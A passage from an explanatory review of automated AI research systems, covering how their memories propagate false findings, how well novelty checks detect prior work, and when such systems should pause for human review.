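Their immune-cell study shows why such details matter. In round 2, DiscoveryAgent found that genes that probably cause autoimmune disease did not influence more genes than their neighbours on the same stretch of DNA. In round 3, it found that they did influence more genes than the average gene in the experiment. The two results are compatible, but they would seem to contradict each other in a summary that left out the comparison groups.

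The report can grow long because it keeps so much detail, and the director has to read it along with its own conversation. When that conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software replaces the earlier turns with a summary of the hypothesis, the results so far and the remaining steps. This summarizing happens within a round and is separate from the empirical memory.

The *procedural memory* describes the code. The coding agent starts afresh with every query, so it first reads a short overview of the files written for earlier queries. A longer document, which it can search when needed, describes the code in detail. Two other agents keep these documents up to date. This saves the coding agent from writing the same function twice, but if a function written for an early query groups genes wrongly, the agent may reuse it for a later query without checking its code.

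Queen and colleagues say it was too expensive to comprehensively test the system's components by removing them one at a time. DiscoveryAgent's results therefore can't be credited to either memory.

### AI-Supervisor: a map with labels for doubt

*AI-Supervisor* (Long, 2026) describes a system that maps a research field, mainly to find gaps, meaning problems that existing methods leave unsolved. The map is a knowledge graph, a network in which labelled links connect papers, methods, the components of methods, benchmarks, limitations and gaps. A link might record that a method *uses* a component, or that a component *causes* a gap. Links that record a test on a benchmark also include the scores.

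The map is *W* = (*V*, *E*, *U*, *M*), where *V* is the set of items, *E* the set of links and *M* the scores. *U* gives every item and link a value of 1, which changes to 0 when it is verified. To verify gaps, several agents investigate separately, then read one another's findings and report again. A gap's value changes to 0 if at least two agents report it in this second round.

Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence when they have read each other's work than when they reached the same answer separately. The agents in Long's experiments also all ran on one language model, as AutoResearchClaw's debaters did. On 15 tasks, Long's procedure raised precision (the share of proposed gaps that matched the one a published paper later addressed) to 0.297, from 0.240 for the best single agent. Pooling every agent's gaps gave 0.227. A gap that fails to match could still be real, but a "verified"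 label earned this way is only weak evidence that a gap is real.

The label is also permanent. The system updates it with the rule *U*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = min(*U*ₜ(*x*), Δ*U*ₜ(*x*)), where Δ*U*ₜ(*x*) is the latest assessment. Once the value reaches 0, it stays there whatever later tests find. The system never deletes items either. Long presents this as an advantage because it guarantees that knowledge accumulates from one project to the next, but mistakes accumulate too. A value of 1 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that nobody has tested a claim or that somebody tried and failed to reproduce it. Long acknowledges that two values can't distinguish weak support from strong, and proposes a continuous scale for future work.

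Long tested the map against other kinds of memory. The system ran three related AI-safety projects in a row, with four memory arrangements.

| Memory | Gaps found | Projects that used earlier knowledge | Links between projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map kept and updated throughout | 15 | 3 of 3 | 16 |
| New map for each project | 15 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Text summaries of earlier projects | 15 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
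| Map built once and never updated | 15 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The experiment suggests that carrying something over from earlier projects is useful, but it provides much less evidence on whether a graph is better than plain text. Text summaries contain no links to count, so they were bound to score zero in the last column. Their score of two projects is also the most one would expect, because the first project had no earlier project to learn from. It is unclear how the graph reached three.

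### AutoResearchClaw: lessons that fade

AI-Supervisor carries facts about a field from project to project, while AutoResearchClaw carries over advice on avoiding past problems. At the end of each run, AutoResearchClaw extracts lessons from code repairs, changes of direction, human feedback and checks on the results. Each lesson has a category, a severity between 0 and 1, and a recommended way to avoid the problem. In the next run, the system retrieves lessons in the relevant categories, ranks them and adds them to the agents' prompts as text, so the language model needs no further training.

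Liu and colleagues rank the lessons by a weight that declines with age:

*w* = *s* × exp(−ln 2 × Δ*t* / *T*)

Here *s* is the severity, Δ*t* is the time since the system recorded the lesson, and *T* is the half-life of the weight, 30 days by default. After 60 days, or two half-lives, a lesson with a severity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2, so a lesson from today with a severity of 0.3 would rank above it. In general, an old lesson of severity *s*₁ ranks below a new one of severity *s*₂ after *T* × log₂(*s*₁/*s*₂) days, which is about 42 days in this example.

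Fading suits some lessons better than others. Advice about a bug in a software library is often useless after the next update, but a warning against choosing a model by its test score is still valid a year later. The formula treats both alike because it depends only on severity and age. If the system repeats an old mistake, it can record a new lesson at full weight, but only after the mistake has wasted another run.

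Liu and colleagues tested the store as they tested the debates, by removing it. Average paper quality fell from 5.62 to 5.14, and the number of topics with a finished paper fell from all ten to nine. The average leaves out the unfinished topic, so it slightly understates the loss. The evidence for a benefit is still modest, because the scores are again the best of three attempts, completion differed by only one topic, and Liu and colleagues give a p-value for removing the debates but not for removing the store. They say the store helps the system avoid known failures more than it improves its best work.

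### How a false finding survives

The invented mouse experiment, in which six mice received a drug and six did not, shows how a world state can go wrong. Suppose the laboratory took liver samples from the treated mice in the morning and from the untreated mice in the evening. Many liver genes follow a daily rhythm, so the time of day alone could produce a difference that looks like a drug effect.

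In cycle 2, when a system like BioAgents Deep Research first turns to the data, the data-analysis agent finds that genes for burning fat are more active in the treated mice. It also notes that the sampling times differed, which might explain the result. The reflection agent, condensing several outputs, writes a single insight, "The drug activates fat-burning genes." The caveat remains in the task's stored output, but the next cycle works mainly from the summary.

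In cycle 3, the system treats the insight as a premise, so the planner investigates how the drug activates these genes rather than whether it does. A literature search finds dozens of papers on drugs that work this way. The papers are sound but concern other drugs, and the system now cites them in support of the hypothesis that this drug reduces liver fat by activating a known set of genes.

In cycle 4, two tasks run in parallel. An analysis of the same 12 mice ranks the fat-burning genes and identifies the one that responded most. A literature search finds a study of this drug in which every sample was taken at the same hour and no effect was seen. The world state now contains conflicting entries. Two analyses and many papers support the effect and only one paper contradicts it, so the reflection agent notes that the drug activates the genes "although one study found no effect". The hypothesis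 agent then revises the hypothesis to say that the drug works only under certain conditions, which the next cycle will look for.

No code failed, and most of the steps were reasonable. The single paper was the best evidence in the world state, because the two analyses shared a flaw and the other papers were not about this drug. The system can't discover this by counting entries for and against. In semi-autonomous mode, a contradiction like this should make the system pause for human review, but the reflection agent has already rewritten it as a minor exception.

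DiscoveryAgent's immune-cell study had similar problems. The faulty grouping of genes by name dates from round 3 and went unnoticed until the later audit, so it could have influenced the rounds in between, though it is hard to tell whether it did. In round 12, the system reported that "relay genes", which respond to many genes and also influence many others, were unusually promising drug targets. Audit agents later adjusted for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held up. Better summaries wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the system hadn't considered the problem in its original analysis and so had no caveat to pass on.

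Existing experiments provide little evidence of how much damage a false entry does. Bioinfoysis lost 22 percentage points of accuracy without its memory, and AutoResearchClaw lost about half a point of quality without its lesson store, but both results measure the benefit of having a record at all. A more direct experiment would plant a false entry in the world state at a chosen cycle during a live run and count how many later claims depended on it. Queen and colleagues already use a similar method, inserting errors into research records to see whether audit agents find them.

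### Links, labels and saved states

The most common safeguard is linking claims to evidence. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a paper or the notebook of code behind it, and BioAgents reports list the tasks that support each discovery. In the mouse example, a scientist who followed the link back to cycle 2 would find the missing caveat. But the links would all look correct, because each leads to a real output or paper. Readers can use links to check a claim, but a linked claim can still be wrong. Experts judged about a fifth of the statements sampled from Kosmos reports to be inaccurate.

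AutoResearchClaw enforces some of its links automatically. During the experiments, it builds a registry of every number the code produces. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it, and the system rejects a paper if any number in its abstract or results has no match in the registry. In one experiment, which compared eight methods for choosing between models, a malfunction gave all eight a bias of zero. The paper still passed the check because the code had produced those zeros. Liu and colleagues conclude that such a check is necessary but not sufficient.

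The links in BioAgents also run in only one direction. A discovery points to the tasks behind it, but the documented record of a task has no field for the insight that prompted it. If a scientist deleted the false insight from cycle 2, the software couldn't identify the searches, analyses and hypotheses that were based on it. Someone would have to read the later cycles and decide which results were still valid.

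Uncertainty labels could stop agents from treating a tentative finding as a premise, provided that the labels record why it is tentative and can be downgraded as well as upgraded. AI-Supervisor's labels meet neither condition, so in the mouse example, two agents reading the same flawed comparison could easily agree on it and make the false finding permanently verified. BioAgents has part of a better solution, because its data-analysis agent stores caveats as a separate type of entry. However, the documented world state has no field for them, so a caveat loses its separate status just when other agents begin to rely on the finding.

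The remaining safeguard is to keep saved states, which are stored copies of code, data and records used to inspect, restore or resume a run. DiscoveryAgent saves one after every query, including the agents' conversations, the results so far, the current report and the settings. At the end of a round, the system also stores the report from before and after it is merged with the empirical memory, so a reader can see what the merger changed. Git, a version-control program, separately tracks the code, data and figures, and labels each change with its round and query. If a run stops unexpectedly, it resumes from the last saved query, or from the choice of the next hypothesis if it stopped between rounds. Queen and colleagues used these copies to return to an earlier round after a case of data leakage.

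*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents hand work to one another as versioned files, such as proposals, experiment folders and paper drafts, so each project keeps a history of its decisions and failures. Before a file moves to the next stage, a critic tries to find fault with it. The critic starts without the conversation that produced the file and, where possible, runs on a different language model, which makes it less likely to share the assumptions behind the file. However, many stages also draw on a shared collection of notes about the literature, so a mistake there could reach several projects at once.

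Restoring a saved state helps only if someone knows when the error entered. In the mouse example, the conflict appears in cycle 4, but the false insight entered the world state in cycle 2, when the reflection agent left the caveat out of its summary. A run restored from the start of cycle 3 would still contain the false insight. The scientist would have to return to the middle of cycle 2, before the agent wrote the summary, and make sure that the caveat went into the record this time.

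## Can the system tell whether a finding is new?

BioAgents Deep Research attaches a note on novelty to each discovery, and that note depends on the system's literature and novelty agents. Weidener and colleagues benchmarked neither, so the evidence on how well such checks work comes from tests of similar tools.

### How the literature agent searches

The literature agent receives a question in ordinary language, a choice of databases and a choice between fast and deep mode. A language model picks out the scientific concepts and any date limits, then writes a query for each database in that database's syntax. The queries run in parallel on up to seven sources: arXiv for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), PubMed for biomedicine, Semantic Scholar for citation networks, Google Scholar for general coverage, CrossRef for article identifiers, ClinicalTrials.gov for trials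 and UniProt for proteins. If one database fails, the others still return results, but a scientist needs to know about the failure because missing results can be mistaken for a gap in the literature.

The queries usually return several hundred documents, which the agent narrows down in two steps. First, an embedding model turns the question and each abstract into vectors (long lists of numbers), which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos θ = **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point the same way. This step is fast enough to filter hundreds of abstracts. A language model then scores the remaining papers for relevance, gives a reason for each score, and keeps 15 to 25. A relevant paper with an unusually worded abstract may be dropped before the language model reads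 it.

Fast mode takes seconds and uses only titles, abstracts and citations. Deep mode takes one to two minutes. It downloads the full papers it can get, splits them into passages by section, and retrieves the passages closest to the question. It uses these to write a summary, an answer with citations, and a table linking each claim to its sources. If there isn't enough evidence for an answer, the agent returns a ranked list of papers with excerpts.

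### From a claim to a verdict

The novelty agent splits a claim into an intervention (what the researchers change), a target (the biological entity or process it acts on), a metric (what they measure) and an organism. Suppose a system finds that velorin, a fictional drug, reduces liver inflammation in mice, as measured by the protein interleukin-6. The intervention is velorin, the target is liver inflammation, the metric is the level of interleukin-6, and the organism is the mouse.

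A language model proposes synonyms for each component. Liver inflammation might also appear as "hepatic inflammation" or "hepatitis", and velorin might appear in early papers as "KX-417", the manufacturer's code before the drug had a name. The agent combines each name for the intervention with each name for the target, so two names for velorin and three for liver inflammation give six queries. It also searches a local store of papers by meaning, to catch work that uses unusual terms.

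The agent then sorts the papers by the words in their titles and abstracts. A paper that mentions both the intervention and the target is an exact match. One with only the intervention is a "related method", one with only the target is a "related target", and one with neither is irrelevant. A language model can re-examine the highest-scoring papers. If the full text is available, the agent also extracts sentences that contain both terms, which helps exclude papers that mention velorin and liver inflammation in unrelated sections.

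Finally, the agent chooses one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Earlier work that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The claim repeats existing work exactly | Velorin, liver inflammation and interleukin-6 in mice |
| Subset | The claim is narrower than an existing study | Velorin and inflammation in several mouse organs, including the liver |
| Superset | The claim is broader than an existing study | Velorin and liver inflammation in a single strain of mice |
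| Near miss | Existing work is very similar but takes a distinct approach | A close chemical relative of velorin in mouse livers |
| Novel | No substantial overlap with the literature | Only studies of unrelated drugs |

Suppose a ten-year-old paper reports that KX-417, another name for velorin, lowers interleukin-6 in the inflamed livers of mice. The correct verdict is "identical". If the language model doesn't list KX-417 as a synonym for velorin, the agent runs only three of the six queries, and all three search for "velorin", a name that doesn't appear in the paper. The search by meaning might still find the paper, but the sorting step would then label it a "related target", along with every other paper on liver inflammation. With no exact match, the agent is likely to return "novel". The missing synonym affects both steps because the agent uses the same list to search and to sort.

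Weidener and colleagues point out other problems besides synonyms: one term can have several meanings, fields have their own vocabularies, and terms change over time. A laboratory paper may describe a drug's mechanism in biochemical terms while a trial report describes the same mechanism through patients' symptoms.

### What the search misses

The literature agent can read only freely available papers in full. Weidener and colleagues cite estimates that these make up 46 to 50% of newly published papers. The share exceeds 80% in astronomy and tropical medicine, is roughly 50 to 55% in biomedicine, and falls below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. They conclude that such systems may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. That figure probably overstates the problem for the first pass of a novelty check, which uses titles and abstracts, because PubMed lists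 abstracts of many paywalled articles. But the agent can't find a result that appears only in the body of a paywalled paper.

Weidener and colleagues support their concern by reporting that AI tools limited to open-access papers found 39.5% of relevant studies, against 94.5% for conventional searches. The original study, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025), tested only one commercial tool, Elicit Pro, in February and March 2025. Lau and Golder gave Elicit the questions from four finished reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit screened the 500 Semantic Scholar papers it ranked as most relevant against the review's criteria. Its sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that it found and kept, ranged from 25.5% to 69.2%.

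Across the four reviews, Elicit missed 125 of the 195 publications that the reviewers had included, and paywalls don't explain most of these misses. Elicit found 34 of the 125 but wrongly screened them out, and it never found the other 91. Semantic Scholar listed 76 of those 91, and 51 of the 76 were open access. Lau and Golder therefore blame the way Elicit searches more than its access to journals. The 94.5% also overstates how well conventional searching works, because the list of relevant studies contained only what the reviewers had found plus 11 that Elicit added, and so left out any study that both missed.

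Of the studies Elicit selected, 41.8% were relevant, compared with 7.55% of the records that the conventional searches returned. This higher precision is useful to someone who wants a few good papers quickly, but a novelty check needs sensitivity. If a search finds any given paper with probability *s*, and *k* papers already report the finding, the probability of missing them all is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With *s* at 0.395, a search would miss a single earlier paper 60% of the time and all of three papers 22% of the time. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes independent misses, and a search that misses one paper with an unfamiliar term tends to miss others that use the same term.

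Newer tools search better, but they still don't find everything. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, three heart specialists rated the references that five tools returned, without knowing which tool had found them. Of the references ChatGPT-5 returned, 90% were relevant, but it found only 60% of the ones the specialists considered most important. In a separate comparison limited to clinical studies, ChatGPT-5's references and those in human systematic reviews overlapped by 42%.

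### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Once the system has found the right paper, it must still recognise that the paper contains the same idea. Many tools rely on text similarity for this. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated research ideas, calculates novelty as 0.7 × *s*(sim) + 0.3 × *s*(LLM), where *s*(sim) depends on how closely an idea resembles published papers and *s*(LLM) is a language model's rating. *LigBench* treats similarity as more objective and so gives it the greater weight. The calculation may be consistent but still give the wrong answer, because two texts can describe the same idea in different words, or different ideas in nearly the same words.

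Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested novelty metrics without needing to know how novel each paper really was. They changed the collection of earlier work and checked whether a paper's score moved in the right direction. For instance, the score should fall if a copy of the paper is added to the collection. Two metrics based on the distance between embeddings passed this test almost every time, even when the copy was paraphrased. But when Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and spread them over several other papers, the two metrics' scores fell for only 66% and 53% of papers.

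The first of these measures defines novelty as the distance to the nearest earlier paper, *N*(*P*) = min *d*(*P*, *q*) over all earlier papers *q*. If five earlier papers each contain a fifth of the idea in *P*, none of them is close to *P* as a whole, so the distance is large even though every part of the idea is old.

A combination of existing ideas may still be a real contribution. Weidener and colleagues cite Uzzi and colleagues' analysis of 17.9 million articles, which found that the most influential articles combined novelty with conventional elements. A check that rejects any idea with substantial overlap would tend to reject such work, while one that looks for a single close match would accept a combination even if any specialist would consider it obvious. Distinguishing a valuable combination from an obvious one takes knowledge of the field, which a distance score doesn't provide.

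### Are AI-generated ideas new?

Human reviewers also find novelty hard to judge. In an earlier experiment, experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether that advantage would survive once researchers carried the ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language technology. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

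On a ten-point scale, average novelty fell from 5.78 to 4.73 for the AI ideas and from 4.91 to 4.90 for the human ones. The difference between those changes was statistically significant, but the final gap between the two groups was not, so the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were less novel than the human ones. The drop does show that initial novelty ratings are unreliable. Testing an idea doesn't change whether somebody had it before, so at least some of the original rating must have reflected something else, such as how promising or unusual the proposal sounded.

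Reviewers who only rate novelty may also overlook a direct precedent. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals, four that Si and his colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. They judged that 18 closely copied earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. After Gupta and Pruthi consulted the earlier papers' authors, 12 of these cases were confirmed, or 24% of the 50 documents.

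One of the published examples is a real case of the velorin problem, an old method under a new name. It proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An existing paper had used the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", and its authors confirmed the match. The reviewers in the earlier experiment had not noticed it.

The experiment has no human baseline for the 24%, because the experts didn't search human-written proposals for copying in the same way. Telling them to presume copying may also have encouraged them to see it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It compared AI proposals about automated research with 1,136 human papers from 2026 and measured how much of each an earlier paper had already stated. The human papers restated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than the AI proposals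 did, partly because research groups continue their own work. *IdeaTaste* notes that this result doesn't make the AI proposals more original. But it does show that overlap with earlier work is normal in human research, and the important question is whether the new work acknowledges the overlap and adds something.

### Tests of automated checks

Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers, then tested whether language models could detect the copying with and without having to search for the original. Given the original, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 89% of cases. When they had to find it through Semantic Scholar, detection fell to 68.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the failures in the second test therefore came from the search, even though a disguised version of one paper should be easier to trace than a mixture of several.

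A model can misjudge novelty even when it has the relevant papers. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 1,381 ideas from conference submissions, along with reviewers' novelty ratings and an average of 25 related papers per idea. They asked seven models to rate the ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They scored each rating with *F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct and *R* is the share of ideas with that rating that it found. Averaged over the five ratings, the best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100. No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had rated 1. Yet the models' written explanations included most of the reviewers' arguments, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the rating is right.

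Those scores may make the models look worse than they are, because the reviewers' ratings don't measure novelty alone. Liu and Zhai examined ratings from the same conference in the same years and found that papers with high novelty scores were almost always accepted and papers with low scores were almost always rejected. One automated system's ratings correlated well with the reviewers', at 0.69. But the correlation was still 0.68 after Liu and Zhai replaced the system's summary of the related literature with one written for another paper, chosen at random. The system was apparently responding to how good a paper seemed.

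Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions instead of using conference ratings. They reconstructed 1,434 questions from 746 published papers and had models write alternatives from the same background literature. AI judges tended to rate the AI-written questions as more novel, whereas human experts preferred those from the papers and found many of the AI-written ones too narrow. The AI judges' comparison somewhat favoured the models, because it set the best of five generated questions against one real question. But a research system that generates ideas and uses a language model to select them could easily share the AI judges' preference.

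The most direct test of the checks inside research systems is from October 2026. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 disguised proposals. A good check should reject a proposal if the earlier papers include the original and accept it if they don't. The team also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that were not in earlier papers but that researchers later published at least in part, which a good check should accept. The table shows four existing checks and ClaimNov, which the team developed.

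| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Rejected after removal of the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| Filter from Si and colleagues' idea generator | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Chain-of-Ideas agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a check can tell new work from old. The filter from the idea generator caught every disguised paper because it rejected nearly everything, while AutoResearchClaw's check, which compares words, accepted nearly everything. In Gupta and Pruthi's earlier study, the same filter discarded only about 1% of proposals. The newer test used a more recent model as judge and small collections of closely related papers, and either could explain the change. A check's past performance therefore doesn't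 reliably predict how it will behave with a different model or database.

ClaimNov doesn't try to judge a whole proposal at once. It extracts up to four claims, finds similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. It orders these ratings *e*₁, *e*₂, … from highest to lowest on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them into a coverage score:

*a* = (*e*₁ + ½*e*₂ + ¼*e*₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

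The claim's novelty is 1 − *a*. If one paper covers a claim completely and nine others are unrelated, *a* is about ½, so the claim gets a novelty score of about 0.5 even though it is entirely old. The score doesn't show that one paper already covers the claim. To avoid relying on it, ClaimNov gives a stronger model the full list of matched claims and their sources. That model wrongly rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas when it had the full list, compared with 11.8% when it saw only the closest abstracts.

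These tests were much smaller and narrower than an open search of the literature. The collections held 20 papers for the disguised proposals and at most 400 for the generated ideas, and all the work was about AI. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because a language model decided which ideas counted as later published, and the team checked its labels with a second model and only a small human audit. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested 160 proposals based on papers whose reviewers had named an earlier source for one of the contributions. Each collection again held only about 20 papers, but ClaimNov ranked the named source first for 21% of the proposals, and a simple comparison of embeddings did so for 37%. A scientist who saw only the top match would usually miss the paper the reviewer had named.

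### From a verdict to a search record

"Novel" in these systems means that a particular search didn't find a match. How reliable that is depends on the search, so a scientist needs to see the synonyms and queries, the databases and dates, any sources that failed, which papers the agent read in full, and the nearest matches. BioAgents' novelty agent already returns much of this, including the queries, the ranked papers with their match types, and counts of how many it found and filtered out. DiscoveryAgent, as Queen and colleagues describe it, also saves its literature searches. In the velorin example, a pharmacologist could notice that the list of synonyms lacks KX-417, or recognise the old paper among the "related targets", but not if the world state keeps only the word "novel".

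In an unattended run, the system acts on its novelty verdict before anyone sees the record. If it wrongly labels a finding "novel", it can spend later cycles pursuing a known result and put a false claim of priority in the final report. It can also drop a promising line of work after a false "identical" verdict, and nobody will know to reopen it.

Even an accurate novelty check can make the remaining findings less reliable, because mistakes look new. Suppose a run produces 100 findings, of which 20 are wrong, 60 are right but already published, and 20 are right and new. If nobody has published the same mistakes before, an accurate check might remove 54 of the 60 published findings and nothing else. The 20 wrong findings would then be among the 46 that remain, raising the share of errors from 20% to 43%. A system should therefore treat a "novel" verdict as a reason to test a finding again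 before building on it. Its report should state what the search covered instead of claiming that the finding is the first of its kind.

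## When should the system stop and ask?

If the system wrongly judges an idea to be novel, a scientist can correct the error before the system builds on it, but only if the system pauses in time. Pauses also delay the research, so designers need a rule for when to pause for human review. Current systems use four rules: they pause at fixed stages, pause between hypotheses, let a gatekeeper agent decide after each cycle whether to pause, or pause when the system's estimated uncertainty passes a threshold.

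### Four rules for placing checkpoints

Fixed gates are the simplest option. Schmidgall and colleagues put one after every subtask in Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode, so that a reviewer can, for example, point out a paper missing from the literature review. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a pipeline for empirical economics with only two gates. At the start, a researcher picks one of several candidate questions or asks for new ones under different constraints. At the end, the researcher decides whether the paper is credible and interesting enough to finalise.

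HLER inspects the dataset before it proposes any questions, so the researcher has fewer unanswerable ones to read. Over 14 runs, it proposed 79 questions, of which 69 (87%) could be answered with the available data and methods. When the same model was given only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field, 34 of its 82 questions (41%) could be answered.

A fixed gate works even if the system has noticed nothing wrong, and the researcher knows in advance when to be available. But the designer has to guess where the serious mistakes will happen. Zhu and Wang stress that economics needs careful research design, such as a sound way to separate cause from coincidence, yet HLER's agents choose the design after the first gate and before the second. A researcher who disagrees with that choice learns of it only from the finished paper.

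DiscoveryAgent pauses between hypotheses, so the scientist sees a result along with its follow-up tests instead of a half-finished analysis. The time between checkpoints depends on how much work each hypothesis takes to test. But if the system makes an early mistake, such as grouping genes by the first letters of their names, no scientist reviews it until the round ends. The system pauses even when the next hypothesis is obvious, although approving it should take little time.

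In the semi-autonomous mode of BioAgents Deep Research, a gatekeeper agent decides after each research cycle whether to continue or pause. Weidener and colleagues intend it to continue as long as the path is clear and each cycle adds enough new information. The system can then run several routine cycles without interruption and consult the scientist after a cycle that produces a surprising result, though the gatekeeper may not recognise that the result is surprising.

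SmartPause, part of Liu and colleagues' AutoResearchClaw, estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrides it and continues without asking at stages the researcher nearly always approves. If a researcher has changed six of the last ten experiment designs but none of the last 20 literature lists, SmartPause will tend to ask about designs but not lists.

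This saves attention, but past approvals can be misleading. Even if the researcher checked all 20 lists carefully, the approvals are limited evidence, because 20 good lists in a row would still occur about 5% of the time if 14% of lists were faulty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Approvals given without checking are no evidence. Once the system stops pausing at a stage, it also gets no more approvals or overrides there, so the threshold can't adjust if the work gets worse. Liu and colleagues compared seven levels of human involvement but did not include SmartPause, so their comparison doesn't show whether a learned threshold beats a fixed gate.

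### The gatekeeper's seven triggers

Weidener and colleagues list seven situations in which the gatekeeper should pause. The examples below are from an invented study of velorin, the fictional drug for liver inflammation in mice.

| Trigger | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Findings that bear on the main hypothesis cannot all be true | One analysis finds that velorin reduces inflammation, while another finds that it increases it |
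| Ambiguous intent | The question has several readings, or the findings lead somewhere the user may not want to go | "Does velorin protect the liver?" could refer to inflammation or to scarring |
| Forked paths | The possible next steps lead in incompatible directions | The project could develop velorin as a treatment, or use it only as a tool for studying how inflammation starts |
| Convergence | The hypothesis is stable and well supported, and further work adds little | Three cycles in a row have supported the same explanation of how velorin works |
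| Low marginal value | The system has sufficiently answered the question | The user asked only whether a higher dose has a larger effect, and the last analysis settled it |
| Interpretive disagreement | The same evidence supports competing conclusions | Treated livers contain fewer immune cells, either because velorin calms inflammation or because it kills the cells |
| Heavy analysis nobody requested | The next step is a large computation that the user did not ask for | The planner wants to train a model on 18,000 genes, but the user asked about one protein |

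When findings contradict each other, someone has to look for a mistake or a difference in method. When experts could interpret the same findings in two ways, every finding may be correct, and the scientist has to suggest a measurement that would distinguish between the explanations. The system has reason to finish when its hypothesis has converged or more work would add little, but a stable hypothesis doesn't always answer the user's question. For example, the system might be confident about how velorin works without having tested whether a higher dose works better.

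None of the seven triggers covers an error that is consistent with the rest of the record. If the data-analysis agent counts one mouse twice and reports 431 genes instead of 412, nothing else in the record contradicts the result, so the gatekeeper has no reason to pause.

### When should a run end?

Even if no trigger applies, semi-autonomous mode stops after five cycles by default. Fully autonomous mode has no gatekeeper, so it runs to its limit of 20 cycles unless the planner proposes no further steps, which Weidener and colleagues take to mean that the system has reached its objective. The idea comes from coding tools that keep working until they meet criteria set at the start. Programmers can often write those criteria as tests that the code must pass, but an objective such as "explain how velorin reduces inflammation" has no such test, so the planner has to judge whether the work is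 finished.

A system that stops when its plan is empty may stop too early, because the planner may have failed to generate further ideas or accepted a false hypothesis. Suppose velorin has no effect, and each cycle runs one independent test with a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% over five cycles and 64% over 20. A planner that stopped at the first apparent success would end many of these runs with a false finding.

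The planner can also continue too long, because almost any result suggests another analysis. In BioAgents, the planner prioritizes tasks that produce new discoveries or add evidence to old ones, and each new discovery leads to novelty searches in the next cycle. A run that answered its question in cycle 6 could continue to cycle 20, spending money on minor findings and risking more errors.

The 20-cycle limit ends the run whether or not the system has reached its objective, so the final report should state whether the planner chose to stop or the run reached the limit. A user can make it easier to decide when to stop by setting a more concrete objective, such as estimating velorin's effect on interleukin-6 to within 10% and then confirming it in a second group of mice.

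### When is a pause worth its cost?

In general, a pause is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Here *p* is the probability that the system has taken a wrong turn, *L* is the loss that correcting it now would avoid, *c* is the probability that the person catches it, and *k* is the loss from pausing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an analysis uses the wrong comparison group, which would waste ten hours of further work, and a scientist would notice the mistake half the time. The expected saving is 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1 hour. That justifies a 15-minute review, but not leaving the system idle overnight if an idle hour is as bad as a wasted one. Because *p*, *L* and *c* are multiplied, asking someone who lacks the expertise to see the problem is pointless, however likely or serious the mistake is.

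The amount of loss that the system can avoid by asking changes during a run. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the value of a missing piece of information at time *t* is at most *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)), where *V*(0) is its value at the start and *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depended on it. If 60% of those actions relied on a wrong assumption, correcting it can recover at most 40% of the original value.

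They tested this by removing information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it at set points during the run. The missing information might be the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use). For two of their three groups of tasks, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never given |
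|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
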